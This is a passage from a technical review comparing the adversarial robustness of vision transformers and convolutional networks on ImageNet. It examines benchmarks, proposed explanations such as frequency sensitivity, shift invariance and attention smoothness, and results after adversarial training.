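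Bai and colleagues showed that a convolutional network of this size can be as robust as DeiT-S to ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 on ImageNet, so attention is not necessary for that level of robustness. They compared only one pair of small models, so the result may not hold for larger networks, and they did not explain why transformers are more robust among ordinary models.

### RobustART: many architectures, one recipe

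Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) covered far more models in their benchmark, RobustART. They trained 49 existing architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using the same light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and learning-rate schedule for every model. The optimiser again differed, with SGD for the convolutional networks and AdamW for the transformers and MLP-Mixers.

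They attacked the models at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5, 2 and 8 grey levels, and also used ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They scored robustness as 100% minus the conditional attack success rate. The five most robust models under AutoAttack were all transformers: two plain ViTs, a DeiT and two versions of ViTAE, which includes some convolutional features. Swin behaved more like a convolutional network, as Shao and colleagues had also found.

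The light recipe did not suit the transformers. ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of only 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Low clean accuracy can inflate a robustness score that counts only correctly classified images, but ViT-B/16 keeps its lead when all images are counted. At the smallest attack budgets, it withstood every attack on 22.3% of the images it had classified correctly, which is 14.8% of all images. WideResNet-101-2 did so on only 9.6% of the images it had classified correctly.

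This lead is confined to very small budgets, as in other studies of ordinary models. At the middle budgets, ViT-B/16 scored 0.06%. Under PGD alone, the DeiTs beat the ResNeXts (ResNets with grouped convolutions) at a budget of half a grey level but lost to them at two grey levels.

RobustART also compares two convolutional models trained with the same optimiser, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3. They have almost equal parameter counts and clean accuracy, but under PGD at half a grey level they scored 36.6% and 23.7% respectively. Training can't easily explain that gap, so architecture makes a real difference to the robustness of ordinary models, even within one family.

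Tang and colleagues then switched individual training techniques on and off for a smaller set of models. MixUp and AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, lowered worst-case robustness in most cases, which is evidence against strong augmentation being the source of the transformers' robustness. When they trained ViT-B/16 with the full DeiT recipe, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its worst-case score at the smallest budgets fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. That score covers only images the model classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all images, it fell only from 14.8% to 14.0%, so most of the apparent loss comes from the rise in clean accuracy. Adversarial training with the full recipe failed to converge, much as DeiT-S had collapsed for Bai and colleagues.

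The optimiser is harder to rule out as the source of the transformers' lead. AdamW usually made the large convolutional networks ResNet-50 and RegNetX less robust than SGD did, which is evidence against this explanation. But it made the compact MobileNetV3 more robust, raising its PGD score from 11.4% to 21.6%. Tang and colleagues did not train their transformers with SGD because they expected the training to fail.

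## Why the two families might respond differently

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why ordinary transformers might withstand slightly larger changes to an image than convolutional networks. Transformers may rely less on fine detail, they may have a weaker built-in tendency to recognise a pattern wherever it appears, or self-attention itself may dampen changes to the image. A good explanation also has to account for Swin, which uses attention but is no more robust than a ResNet, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor convolution but is nearly as robust as a plain ViT.

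### Coarse and fine detail

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a weighted sum of striped and chequered patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading. High-frequency patterns alternate every few pixels and carry edges, texture and noise. According to the frequency explanation, convolutional networks learn to use high-frequency patterns that correlate with the label but are easy to disturb, and ordinary attacks exploit this.

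Shao and colleagues tested the idea by filtering adversarial perturbations. They ran 40 steps of PGD on each model and then computed

x_filtered = x + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x_PGD − x))

where IDCT reverses the transform and M is a mask of ones and zeros. One mask kept a 32 by 32 block of the lowest frequencies, and the other kept a 192 by 192 block of the highest. The table gives robust accuracy at the smallest budget and at one ten times larger.

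| Model | High frequencies, 0.001 | High frequencies, 0.01 | Low frequencies, 0.001 | Low frequencies, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 70.8% | 40.4% | 74.0% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.3% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 62.9% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 56.6% | 6.7% | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 53.1% | 6.8% | 80.3% | 76.4% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 47.7% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 59.0% |

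The plain ViTs withstand high-frequency perturbations far better than the other models. Under low-frequency perturbations, the order reverses for some pairs, such as ConvNeXt-S (76.4%) and ViT-B/16 (55.8%). It does not reverse for ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, which have the same clean accuracy and end up within one percentage point of each other.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the filter is applied after the attack. PGD puts its changes wherever they raise the loss most, so the part left after filtering is not the worst change possible at the remaining frequencies. ConvNeXt's 76.4% may only mean that the attack made few changes at low frequencies. Results at a still larger budget support this suspicion. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.1 increased ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy under low-frequency perturbations from 59.0% to 61.5%, whereas an attack designed for those frequencies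 should have lowered it.

The low-frequency mask also keeps 2% of the patterns while the high-frequency mask keeps 73%, so comparing a model's results in the two halves of the table does not show which frequencies it is more sensitive to. The rows for ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer may not be comparable with the others, since their unfiltered results appear to come from AutoAttack instead of PGD.

Shao and colleagues also compared feature maps from the first block of each network. The maps showed clear edges and lines for the convolutional networks but not for ViT-B/16. However, the researchers enlarged the ViT's input eightfold, to 1,792 pixels a side, to get maps of equal size, and this spreads each edge over more pixels.

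### Attacks built for particular frequencies

Kim and colleagues avoided the filtering problem by optimising the perturbation in the frequency domain. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their attack can multiply the magnitudes, shift the phases or add to the pixel values, and it balances the size of the change against the classifier's loss. They compared models at equal PSNR, so that phase and pixel attacks distorted the image by the same amount.

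The pixel attack was strongest against both ResNets, while the phase attack was strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. When attacks succeeded often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to magnitude and phase changes. Above 45 to 50 dB, where the changes average about one grey level or less, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to the frequency attacks.

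The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies when aimed at ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies when aimed at the other models. Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase changes to one frequency band. Changing only the highest frequencies gave the weakest attack on ViT-B, but on ResNet-50 it gave a stronger attack than changing all frequencies. An optimal unrestricted attack would be at least as strong as the restricted one, because it could also change only the highest frequencies. The unrestricted attack on ResNet-50 therefore missed stronger attacks, and the ResNets may be less robust to phase changes than they appeared.

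A test without any attack also supports the idea that ViTs depend on phase. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B gave the label of the image that supplied the phases 33.92% of the time, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 mostly failed to recognise the combined images, giving neither source image's label in 97.85% of cases.

They also suggest that transformers are highly non-linear along the path of a pixel attack, which misdirects the attack, but closer to linear along the path of a phase attack. They report this measurement for ViT-B and Swin-B but not for a ResNet, so it cannot explain a difference between the families.

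Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered whole adversarial images instead of the perturbations alone. They removed all but the lowest frequencies, then gradually restored the higher ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks first rose to about 40%, because the picture became clearer, and then fell to 0% as the harmful frequencies returned. With only low frequencies present, these networks had almost equal accuracy on clean and adversarial images, while three transformers already had a gap of 10 to 20 points. The patterns were similar on two other datasets and with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

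### Cases the frequency explanation does not fit

In these experiments, the families consistently differed in which frequencies they were sensitive to, but that doesn't show that the difference makes ViTs more robust. Swin-B resembled the ViTs in both Kim and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments, yet Shao and colleagues found it among the least robust models under AutoAttack.

When Benz and colleagues removed high or low frequencies from clean images, the accuracy of MLP-Mixer models followed a similar trend to that of convolutional networks. But in their PGD tests, Mixer-B/16 was about as robust as ViT-B/16.

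Training can also change which frequencies a network is sensitive to without changing its architecture. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, and both became sensitive to the low and middle frequencies of adversarial images, as the transformers were. The frequencies that matter in an attack may therefore be a result of a network's robustness rather than its cause.

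### Recognising a pattern anywhere

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image and averages the results at the end, so its output changes little when a pattern moves. This property is called shift invariance. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows how it can make a classifier easier to fool.

Their simplest example has two training images with d pixels each. One contains a single white dot, with value 1, and the other a single black dot, with value −1. All other pixels are 0. A linear classifier that can use position puts all its weight on the dot's pixel, so the attacker has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

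A shift-invariant linear classifier must give the dot the same score at every position, so all its weights are equal and the score depends only on the sum of the pixels. To bring the white-dot image's sum from 1 to 0, the attacker subtracts 1/d from each of the d pixels, an ℓ2 change of 1/√d. For a 224 by 224 image with one colour channel, that change is 1/224, or about 0.0045, instead of 1.

Singla, Ge and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on one image and its negative. A real convolutional network trained on the two dots also had a distance of about 1/√d. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG were less robust than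 AlexNet, fully connected networks and transformers, but those networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance.

They also found that, in synthetic data, shift invariance reduced robustness only when it raised the data's effective number of dimensions. In at least one simple case, extra dimensions reduced robustness only if they also brought the classes closer together.

Benz and colleagues extended the toy example to a ViT. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with fewer than 5 million parameters, on two images, one with a vertical black stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the convolutional network with an ℓ2 change of 12.55, the fully connected network with 25.06 and the ViT with 27.82. The DDN attack used changes of 17.36, 25.39 and 59.99, so its change for the ViT was more than twice as large as necessary.

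The perturbations were consistent with the theory. The attack covered the convolutional network's image with repeated stripes in the other direction, since a stripe anywhere counts as evidence for that network. On the fully connected network's image, it drew mainly one stripe in the centre. But Benz and colleagues call the connection to real networks "vague", and two training images can hardly establish it.

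Real convolutional networks are only partly shift-invariant. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) attributes this to subsampling, which discards values as the feature maps shrink, and to effects at the image's borders. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), which covers hundreds of pre-trained models, reports that trained ViTs and Mixers often respond more consistently to shifts than convolutional networks do. This is a more serious objection to blaming shift invariance for the weakness of convolutional networks, because it would mean that the models that resist attack better are at least as shift-invariant.

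This objection is not decisive, because the two papers consider different shifts. The Lie derivative measures the response to a very small shift, while the theory covers every possible shift, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. A ViT's output could stay the same when the image shifts by one pixel, yet change when a dog moves from the corner to the centre. Shift invariance is still a plausible partial cause, and it fits MLP-Mixer better than the frequency explanation does.

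### How sharply attention can respond

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. A small constant guarantees that a small change to the input has a small effect on the output. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

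An example with three one-dimensional vectors, x, R and −R, shows why. Each vector serves as its own query, key and value. When x = 0, the first vector attends equally to all three and its output is 0. The slope of its output with respect to x is then (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 1 for R = 1 and 67 for R = 10. R is squared because it affects both the attention scores and the values that attention mixes.

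*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output of softmax changes by at most half as much as its input, in every ℓp norm, so the softmax step is not what makes attention sensitive to small changes in its input. Measurements on attention scores from three sizes of ViT stayed below that limit.

Pixel values are bounded, so the inputs to attention in a trained ViT are too, and the useful Lipschitz constant is the one over a bounded region. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives an upper bound of C√n on this constant, where n is the number of vectors and C depends on the weights and on how large the vectors are. In two language models, the measured constant grew in proportion to n^(1/4) on real text and √n on specially built inputs. For a ViT with 197 vectors, √n is about 14 and n^(1/4) is about 3.7. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound that also depends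 on the attention weights, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several such results.

If anything, these bounds suggest that transformers should be less robust. But an upper bound does not show how a particular ViT responds to photographs, and a convolutional network's Lipschitz constant can be finite but very large.

Shao and colleagues argue in the opposite direction. Attention is mathematically equivalent to a modern form of Hopfield network, which stores patterns and pulls an altered input back towards a stored one. Earlier researchers had found that a simple network of this kind was more robust on MNIST. The analogy doesn't explain why Swin is so much weaker than ViT, since both use the same attention formula.

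Kim and colleagues measured how much their attacks, at about 50 dB, changed the attention maps of DeiT-S. The correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.918 for the pixel attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.873 for the magnitude attack. They suggest that larger shifts in attention explain the phase attack's strength. However, the magnitude attack shifted attention more than the phase attack did and was usually weaker.

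Attention may also distort the measurement of robustness. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes a finding that adversarial training can make numbers in attention blocks round to zero, which masks gradients. A proposed remedy rescales the attention scores before softmax.

### Changing the attention formula

A direct way to test attention's role is to alter it and measure the result. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, replaced the standard formula with

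Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK̄ᵀ) V

where K̄ contains the keys scaled to length 1. In standard attention, a patch with a long key attracts attention from many queries at once. If that patch holds an easy clue, training can lengthen its key further, until the model relies on a few patches and neglects the rest of the object. QUEST prevents this but still lets each query's length control how narrowly it focuses.

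They trained ViT-Tiny on ImageNet with each formula, using the DeiT recipe. The SPSA attack in the table estimates the gradient from random changes to the image.

| Test | Standard attention | QUEST | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.50% | 73.33% | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 54.23% | 56.90% | 2.67 |
| PGD | 43.65% | 45.26% | 1.61 |
| SPSA | 47.17% | 50.70% | 3.53 |
| AutoAttack | 26.57% | 27.29% | 0.72 |

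QUEST's gain is smaller under AutoAttack than on clean images. The attack succeeded on 63.4% of the images that the standard model had classified correctly and on 62.8% of those that QUEST had, so the new formula barely changed how often the attack overturned a correct answer. The perturbations were probably also tiny, since Shao and colleagues measured a similar 23.4% for a DeiT of this size at a budget of 0.001.

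Govindarajan and colleagues also added QUEST to Elliptical attention, an existing variant that compares queries and keys differently. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.35% to 28.54%, and clean accuracy from 71.53% to 72.48%. They did not test a convolutional network, and changes of about one percentage point are far too small to explain the gaps between the families.

### A theory of adversarial training in a simplified transformer

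*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses mathematically how adversarial training affects attention. Its model has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. Each artificial image has M patches. One patch contains one of two signal vectors, which determines the label, and the others contain random noise. Both signals have length s and are at right angles to each other and to the noise. The attacker can move each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ.

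The proofs also assume patches with very many dimensions, small random starting weights and an attack that finds the worst perturbation at every training step. Under these conditions, there are three ranges of τ:

- If τ is below roughly s/log(d_h), where d_h is the length of a query, attention learns to pick out the signal patch almost as it does in ordinary training.
- If τ is larger but still below about s, the attack cancels the updates that would separate signal from noise. Each attention weight stays near 1/M, so the model simply averages the patches and becomes linear.
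- If τ is at least s, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. The attacker can then turn both signals into the same patch.

The linear model in the middle range can still become robust, but it needs M times as many training steps and either more data or a clearer signal. In the first two ranges, the robust test error is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/s)²)

where d is the number of values in a patch, C is a constant and SNR is the signal's length divided by the typical length of the noise. A perturbation half as long as the signal therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter.

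Experiments on artificial images with 16 patches matched the predicted relation between the number of training images and the signal-to-noise ratio. Further tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise, and some of these tests used a standard ViT.

The theory does not predict that either family will be more robust, but it suggests that attention could stop helping when the training attacks are large enough. A transformer would then lose what distinguishes it from a convolutional network. It is unclear whether a budget of 4/255 is large enough for this to happen with photographs, because a real object covers many patches and has no single signal length s to compare with the budget.

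### Correlation and intervention

Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from comparing finished models that differ in several ways at once. The next table lists the experiments that deliberately changed a factor, or came close to doing so.

| Explanation | Predicted direction | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | CNNs weaker to ordinary attacks, transformers weaker to low-frequency ones | A ResNet placed in front of a ViT | Much less robust to high frequencies |
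| Shift invariance | CNNs weaker | Less shift invariance in small CNNs | More robust |
| Steep attention | Transformers weaker | Keys scaled to length 1 | Almost no change under AutoAttack |
| Hopfield analogy | Transformers stronger | Nothing | Untested |

Comparing a plain ViT with a hybrid that has a ResNet in front of the ViT comes closest to testing the frequency explanation on ImageNet. However, adding the ResNet changed more than the frequencies the model uses, and the two models were not otherwise matched.

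Shao and colleagues' best ViT reached 59.8% accuracy through sharpness-aware minimisation, without adversarial training. *In Transformer We Trust?* mistakenly credits that accuracy to adversarial training that steered the model towards low frequencies, so the result is not the better test of the frequency explanation that it appears to be.

The shift-invariance experiment isolates the suspected cause better because it varied that cause within one type of network, but it used only small, simple images. Repeating it with a ResNet on ImageNet would show whether the effect is large enough to matter there. For comparison, changing a ResNet-50's activation function was enough to make it as robust as DeiT-S after adversarial training, and nobody would have predicted that from the explanations above.

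## How the families compare after adversarial training

Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, ordinary classifiers of either family mislabel almost every image. The best adversarially trained classifiers still label more than half of ImageNet images correctly at that budget, so a difference between the families would matter most to someone defending a system if it appeared among these classifiers. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images, and the training used only ℓ∞ attacks.

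### A training recipe for transformers

Transformers initially seemed poorly suited to adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. When adversarially trained with the usual transformer recipe, the small version, XCiT-S12, reached a robust accuracy of only 28.70%, compared with 35.51% for the GELU ResNet-50 described earlier. Without adversarial training, XCiT-S12 has the higher clean accuracy, at 82.0% compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50.

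They looked for a better training recipe by training 32 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes. Among other things, they tried all 16 combinations of four strong augmentations: MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the picture. Using none of the four, or Random Erasing alone, worked best, each giving a robust accuracy 3.84 points higher than using all four. They argue that the attack already makes the training images hard, so further distortion only hinders training.

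The final recipe keeps light augmentation (crops, flips and colour changes) and adds a larger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards small values, and a warm-up during which the attack budget grows to its full size. On full ImageNet, this raised XCiT-S12 from 28.70% to 41.78%, and the largest version, XCiT-L12, reached 47.60%. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the short attacks used during training were more effective against a model trained this way, so the model trained on harder images.

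They presented the result as a reason to switch to transformers, but they also applied the recipe to ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues list the three small models side by side.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.1 million | 66.78% | 37.88% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.0 million | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 71.60% | 44.40% |

The convolutional network ranked first even though the training recipe was tuned on a transformer. This weakens the case for switching to transformers, but it doesn't prove that convolution is better, because the convolutional network is also the largest of the three models. XCiT is also not a clear example of a transformer, since Singh and colleagues count it as a hybrid.

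### ViT, ConvNeXt and a design in between

Singh and colleagues compared ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T with an intermediate design, the isotropic ConvNeXt. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps the same grid of patches throughout, as a ViT does, but passes information between patches with convolutions, as a ConvNeXt does. Comparing it with ViT-S therefore comes close to isolating the effect of attention, and comparing it with ConvNeXt-T shows the effect of shrinking the grid in stages.

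Each design has two versions with different opening layers, or stems. The usual patch stem turns each image patch into a vector in a single step. A convolutional stem reaches the same grid size through several small convolutions, each of which halves the width and height. The ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt need four such layers, and ConvNeXt needs two. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one adds 0.7 million parameters to ViT-S and almost none to ConvNeXt-T.

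The basic training ran for 50 epochs from random weights, with two attack steps per update and random crops as the only augmentation. Singh and colleagues then made three cumulative changes. They started from a classifier already given ordinary training on ImageNet, added heavy augmentation, and extended adversarial training to 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy after each change.

| Model | Basic | Ordinary pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
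|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

("With stem" means with a convolutional stem, here and below.)

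Together, the three changes to training added 11.5 to 13.7 points to every model, more than the gap between any two models in the last column. They also changed which model led. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 3.2 points after basic training, trailed it by 2.1 after pre-training, led by 3.5 with heavy augmentation and finished 1.4 ahead. Stopping after pre-training would have made the transformer look more robust.

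Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt right away, but helped the other two designs only when they trained for longer. This seems to contradict Debenedetti and colleagues, who found heavy augmentation harmful. The initial weights probably explain the disagreement, because Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights. Stronger training attacks explain little of the improvement. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 47.5% with two attack steps and 46.4% with one.

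With patch stems, ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt were never more than 0.7 points apart, so replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was 2.2 points ahead, so attention may help slightly. ConvNeXt-T beat the isotropic version by about four points, although neither uses attention. Shrinking the grid in stages may explain this, but ConvNeXt-T also has about a quarter more parameters.

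The gap between the families stayed at 1.4 points when Singh and colleagues doubled the attack budget from 4/255 to 8/255. They trained their finished models for another 25 epochs against the stronger attacks and tested them at 8/255. ConvNeXt-T kept 29.6% accuracy and ViT-S kept 28.2%, both with convolutional stems.

### Attacks in norms the training did not cover

The families differ far more under types of attack not used in training. Singh and colleagues attacked every model they could obtain, using an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. These models included the GELU ResNet-50 and the transformer that Bai and colleagues had trained to nearly equal robustness. Singh and colleagues list the transformer as a ViT-S. The two were again close under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ResNet's accuracy was 18.16% and the ViT's was 41.40%. Under ℓ1 attacks, the figures were 3.90% and 21.82%.

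On at least 17% of the images, the ResNet withstood the ℓ∞ attacks but not the ℓ2 attacks. A change that moves no value by more than 4/255 fits the ℓ∞ budget, so if a model withstands every such change to an image, a successful ℓ2 attack must move some values by more than that. A change with an ℓ2 length of 2 can do this to at most about 16,000 of the image's 150,528 values, or 11%. The ResNet therefore seems to have learned to resist faint changes spread over the whole picture but not larger changes concentrated in a small part of it.

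Other convolutional networks do much better, so convolution alone does not explain this result. In the next table, "matched pair" means the two models from Bai and colleagues, "light recipe" means the training used by Debenedetti and colleagues, and "full recipe" means the 300-epoch training used by Singh and colleagues. RobArch-S is a convolutional network from a study of ResNet design choices.

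| Model | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Matched pair | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S | Matched pair | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| RobArch-S | Its designers' own | 44.12% | 39.88% | 15.46% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Light recipe | 44.40% | 45.32% | 21.76% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Full recipe | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | Full recipe | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
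| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | Full recipe | 45.90% | 49.24% | 27.84% |
| ViT-S | Full recipe | 44.04% | 37.52% | 15.12% |
| ViT-S with stem | Full recipe | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |

ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe reached 45.32% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, well above the ViT-S in the matched pair, so convolution alone can't explain the ResNet's weakness. The cause must involve something more specific to the older ResNet design or to how people train it. A larger ResNet-101 from another group reached 25.62% under ℓ2, only a little better than the ResNet in the matched pair.

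The training recipe also affects the robustness of a fixed architecture. Moving ConvNeXt-T from the light recipe to the full one raised its ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 7.3 points. The ablation suggests that the cause is heavy augmentation, which cut ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% with a patch stem but raised it from 42.4% to 47.8% with a convolutional stem.

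In these small models, the stem mattered more than the family. After the full recipe, the convolutional stem added 10 to 13 points to each of the three designs under ℓ2 and 9 to 13 under ℓ1, but only 0.9 to 4.0 under ℓ∞. With the stem in place, the three designs were within two points of one another under ℓ2. Singh and colleagues saw a related effect in InternImage, a recent model with a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left the model's ℓ∞ robustness unchanged but reduced its robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They call the reason an open question.

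A different kind of pre-training can have much the same effect as a convolutional stem. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) hide 75% of an image's patches, attack the visible ones and train the network to reconstruct the clean picture. They also penalize information about the perturbation in the network's internal representation. They then discard the part of the network that produces the reconstruction, attach a classification layer and run ordinary adversarial training. A ViT-S with a patch stem reached 46.16% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 49.12% under ℓ2 attacks, nearly matching the ℓ2 accuracy that Singh and colleagues got with a convolutional stem. ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy rose only from 48.60% to 48.76%.

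### The same comparison at base size

The fairest comparison of larger models is between two that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs with two attack steps. Both have a convolutional stem and about 88 million parameters.

| | ConvNeXt-B with stem | ViT-B with stem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.90% | 76.30% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 56.14% | 54.66% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 49.12% | 56.30% |
| ℓ1, 75 | 23.34% | 32.06% |

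ConvNeXt's ℓ∞ lead is 74 of the 5,000 images. By the earlier calculation for paired samples, chance in which images were chosen could explain the lead only if the two models disagreed on more than about 1,400 of them. The lead is probably real for these two networks, though another training run of each might change it. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S on ImageNet three times and found a standard deviation of 0.08 points under PGD, which suggests that random variation between training runs has a small effect, at least with their method.

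ViT-B's leads in the other two norms are much larger, at 7.2 and 8.7 points, and the stem can't explain them because both models have one. Versions with patch stems, trained for 50 epochs, showed the same pattern. ConvNeXt-B was 4.3 points more robust under ℓ∞, while ViT-B was 3.6 points more robust under ℓ2 and 9.4 under ℓ1. The stem also had a much smaller effect at this size than in the small models, raising ViT-B's ℓ2 accuracy by 2.2 points and lowering its ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9.

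Attention in general doesn't explain ViT-B's advantage either. A Swin-B from ARES, a library of attacks and robust models, kept 47.86% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 23.91% under ℓ1 attacks, about the same as ConvNeXt-B. Swin and ConvNeXt both shrink their grids in stages, whereas the plain ViT keeps its grid the same size, so the grid may matter more than whether a model uses attention or convolution. An isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses convolution on a fixed-size grid, could test this, but Singh and colleagues trained only a small version.

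The researchers conclude that there is no clear winner. Which model is preferable depends on whether the attacker stays within the norm used in training. If an attacker could use whichever of the three norms works best on each image, accuracy would be at most 23.34% for ConvNeXt-B and 32.06% for ViT-B, since accuracy against all three can't exceed the lowest accuracy against any one. ViT-B would probably do better, but the researchers don't report how many images each model classifies correctly under all three attacks.

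### The most robust ImageNet models

The public *RobustBench* list shows how larger networks compare. These were its leading ImageNet entries as of May 2026, with the most robust plain ViT added at the end. All figures are for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255.

| Rank | Model | Family | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, MIMIR | Transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L, ARES | Transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |
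| 3 | Swin-L, MeanSparse | Transformer | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | Both | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L, ARES | Convolutional | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 6 | ConvNeXt-L, MeanSparse | Convolutional | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with stem | Convolutional | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 12 | ViT-B with stem | Transformer | 76.30% | 54.66% |

Transformers hold the first three places, but the margins are small. The first two entries differ by six images out of 5,000. The ARES Swin-L leads the ARES ConvNeXt-L by 1.1 points, with similar training and almost the same number of parameters (about 197 million). At base size, the ARES Swin leads the ARES ConvNeXt by 0.3 points, 56.16% to 55.82%.

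Swin ranks above plain ViTs on the list, although it was among the weakest models in Shao and colleagues' tests of ordinary classifiers, where plain ViTs were the strongest. The ranking of ordinary models at tiny perturbation budgets is therefore a poor guide to their ranking after adversarial training. Plain ViTs rank lower partly because nobody has entered one larger than ViT-B.

MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network to make it more robust, shows how easily such rankings can change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the models on RobustBench, lists the MeanSparse Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet model, at 62.12%, but RobustBench itself lists it at 58.92%. The difference is probably because *VanillaBench* used AutoAttack results, while RobustBench also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. If so, an adapted attack removed the whole apparent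 gain and left the modified network scoring slightly below the original Swin-L.

**Comparisons within one library.** Lists from a single group often combine different model sizes and training recipes, even though they look fairer than a public ranking. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed the robust accuracy of four models from the ARES library on 1,000 images. ResNet-101 had 42.2%, ViT-B 49.7%, ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and Swin-L 62.3%. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L each have more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B and more than four times as many as ResNet-101, which also had a shorter training schedule.

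Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 47.42% for Swin-B, 43.04% for ViT-B, 41.04% for ResNet-101 and 34.9% for ResNet-50 in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit from Alibaba. By default, the toolkit trains convolutional networks for 90 epochs with light augmentation and transformers for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. The families overlap even though the results include no ConvNeXt, as the convolutional EfficientNet-B3 reached 41.72% and the transformer ViT-S reached 39.20%.

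The plain ViT-B's robust accuracy varies widely with the training recipe. With a patch stem, it is 43.04% in EasyRobust, 49.7% in ARES, 50.02% after 50 epochs with Singh and colleagues' method, and 54.28% with MIMIR. This 11-point range is several times the gap between the best Swin and ConvNeXt models of equal size.

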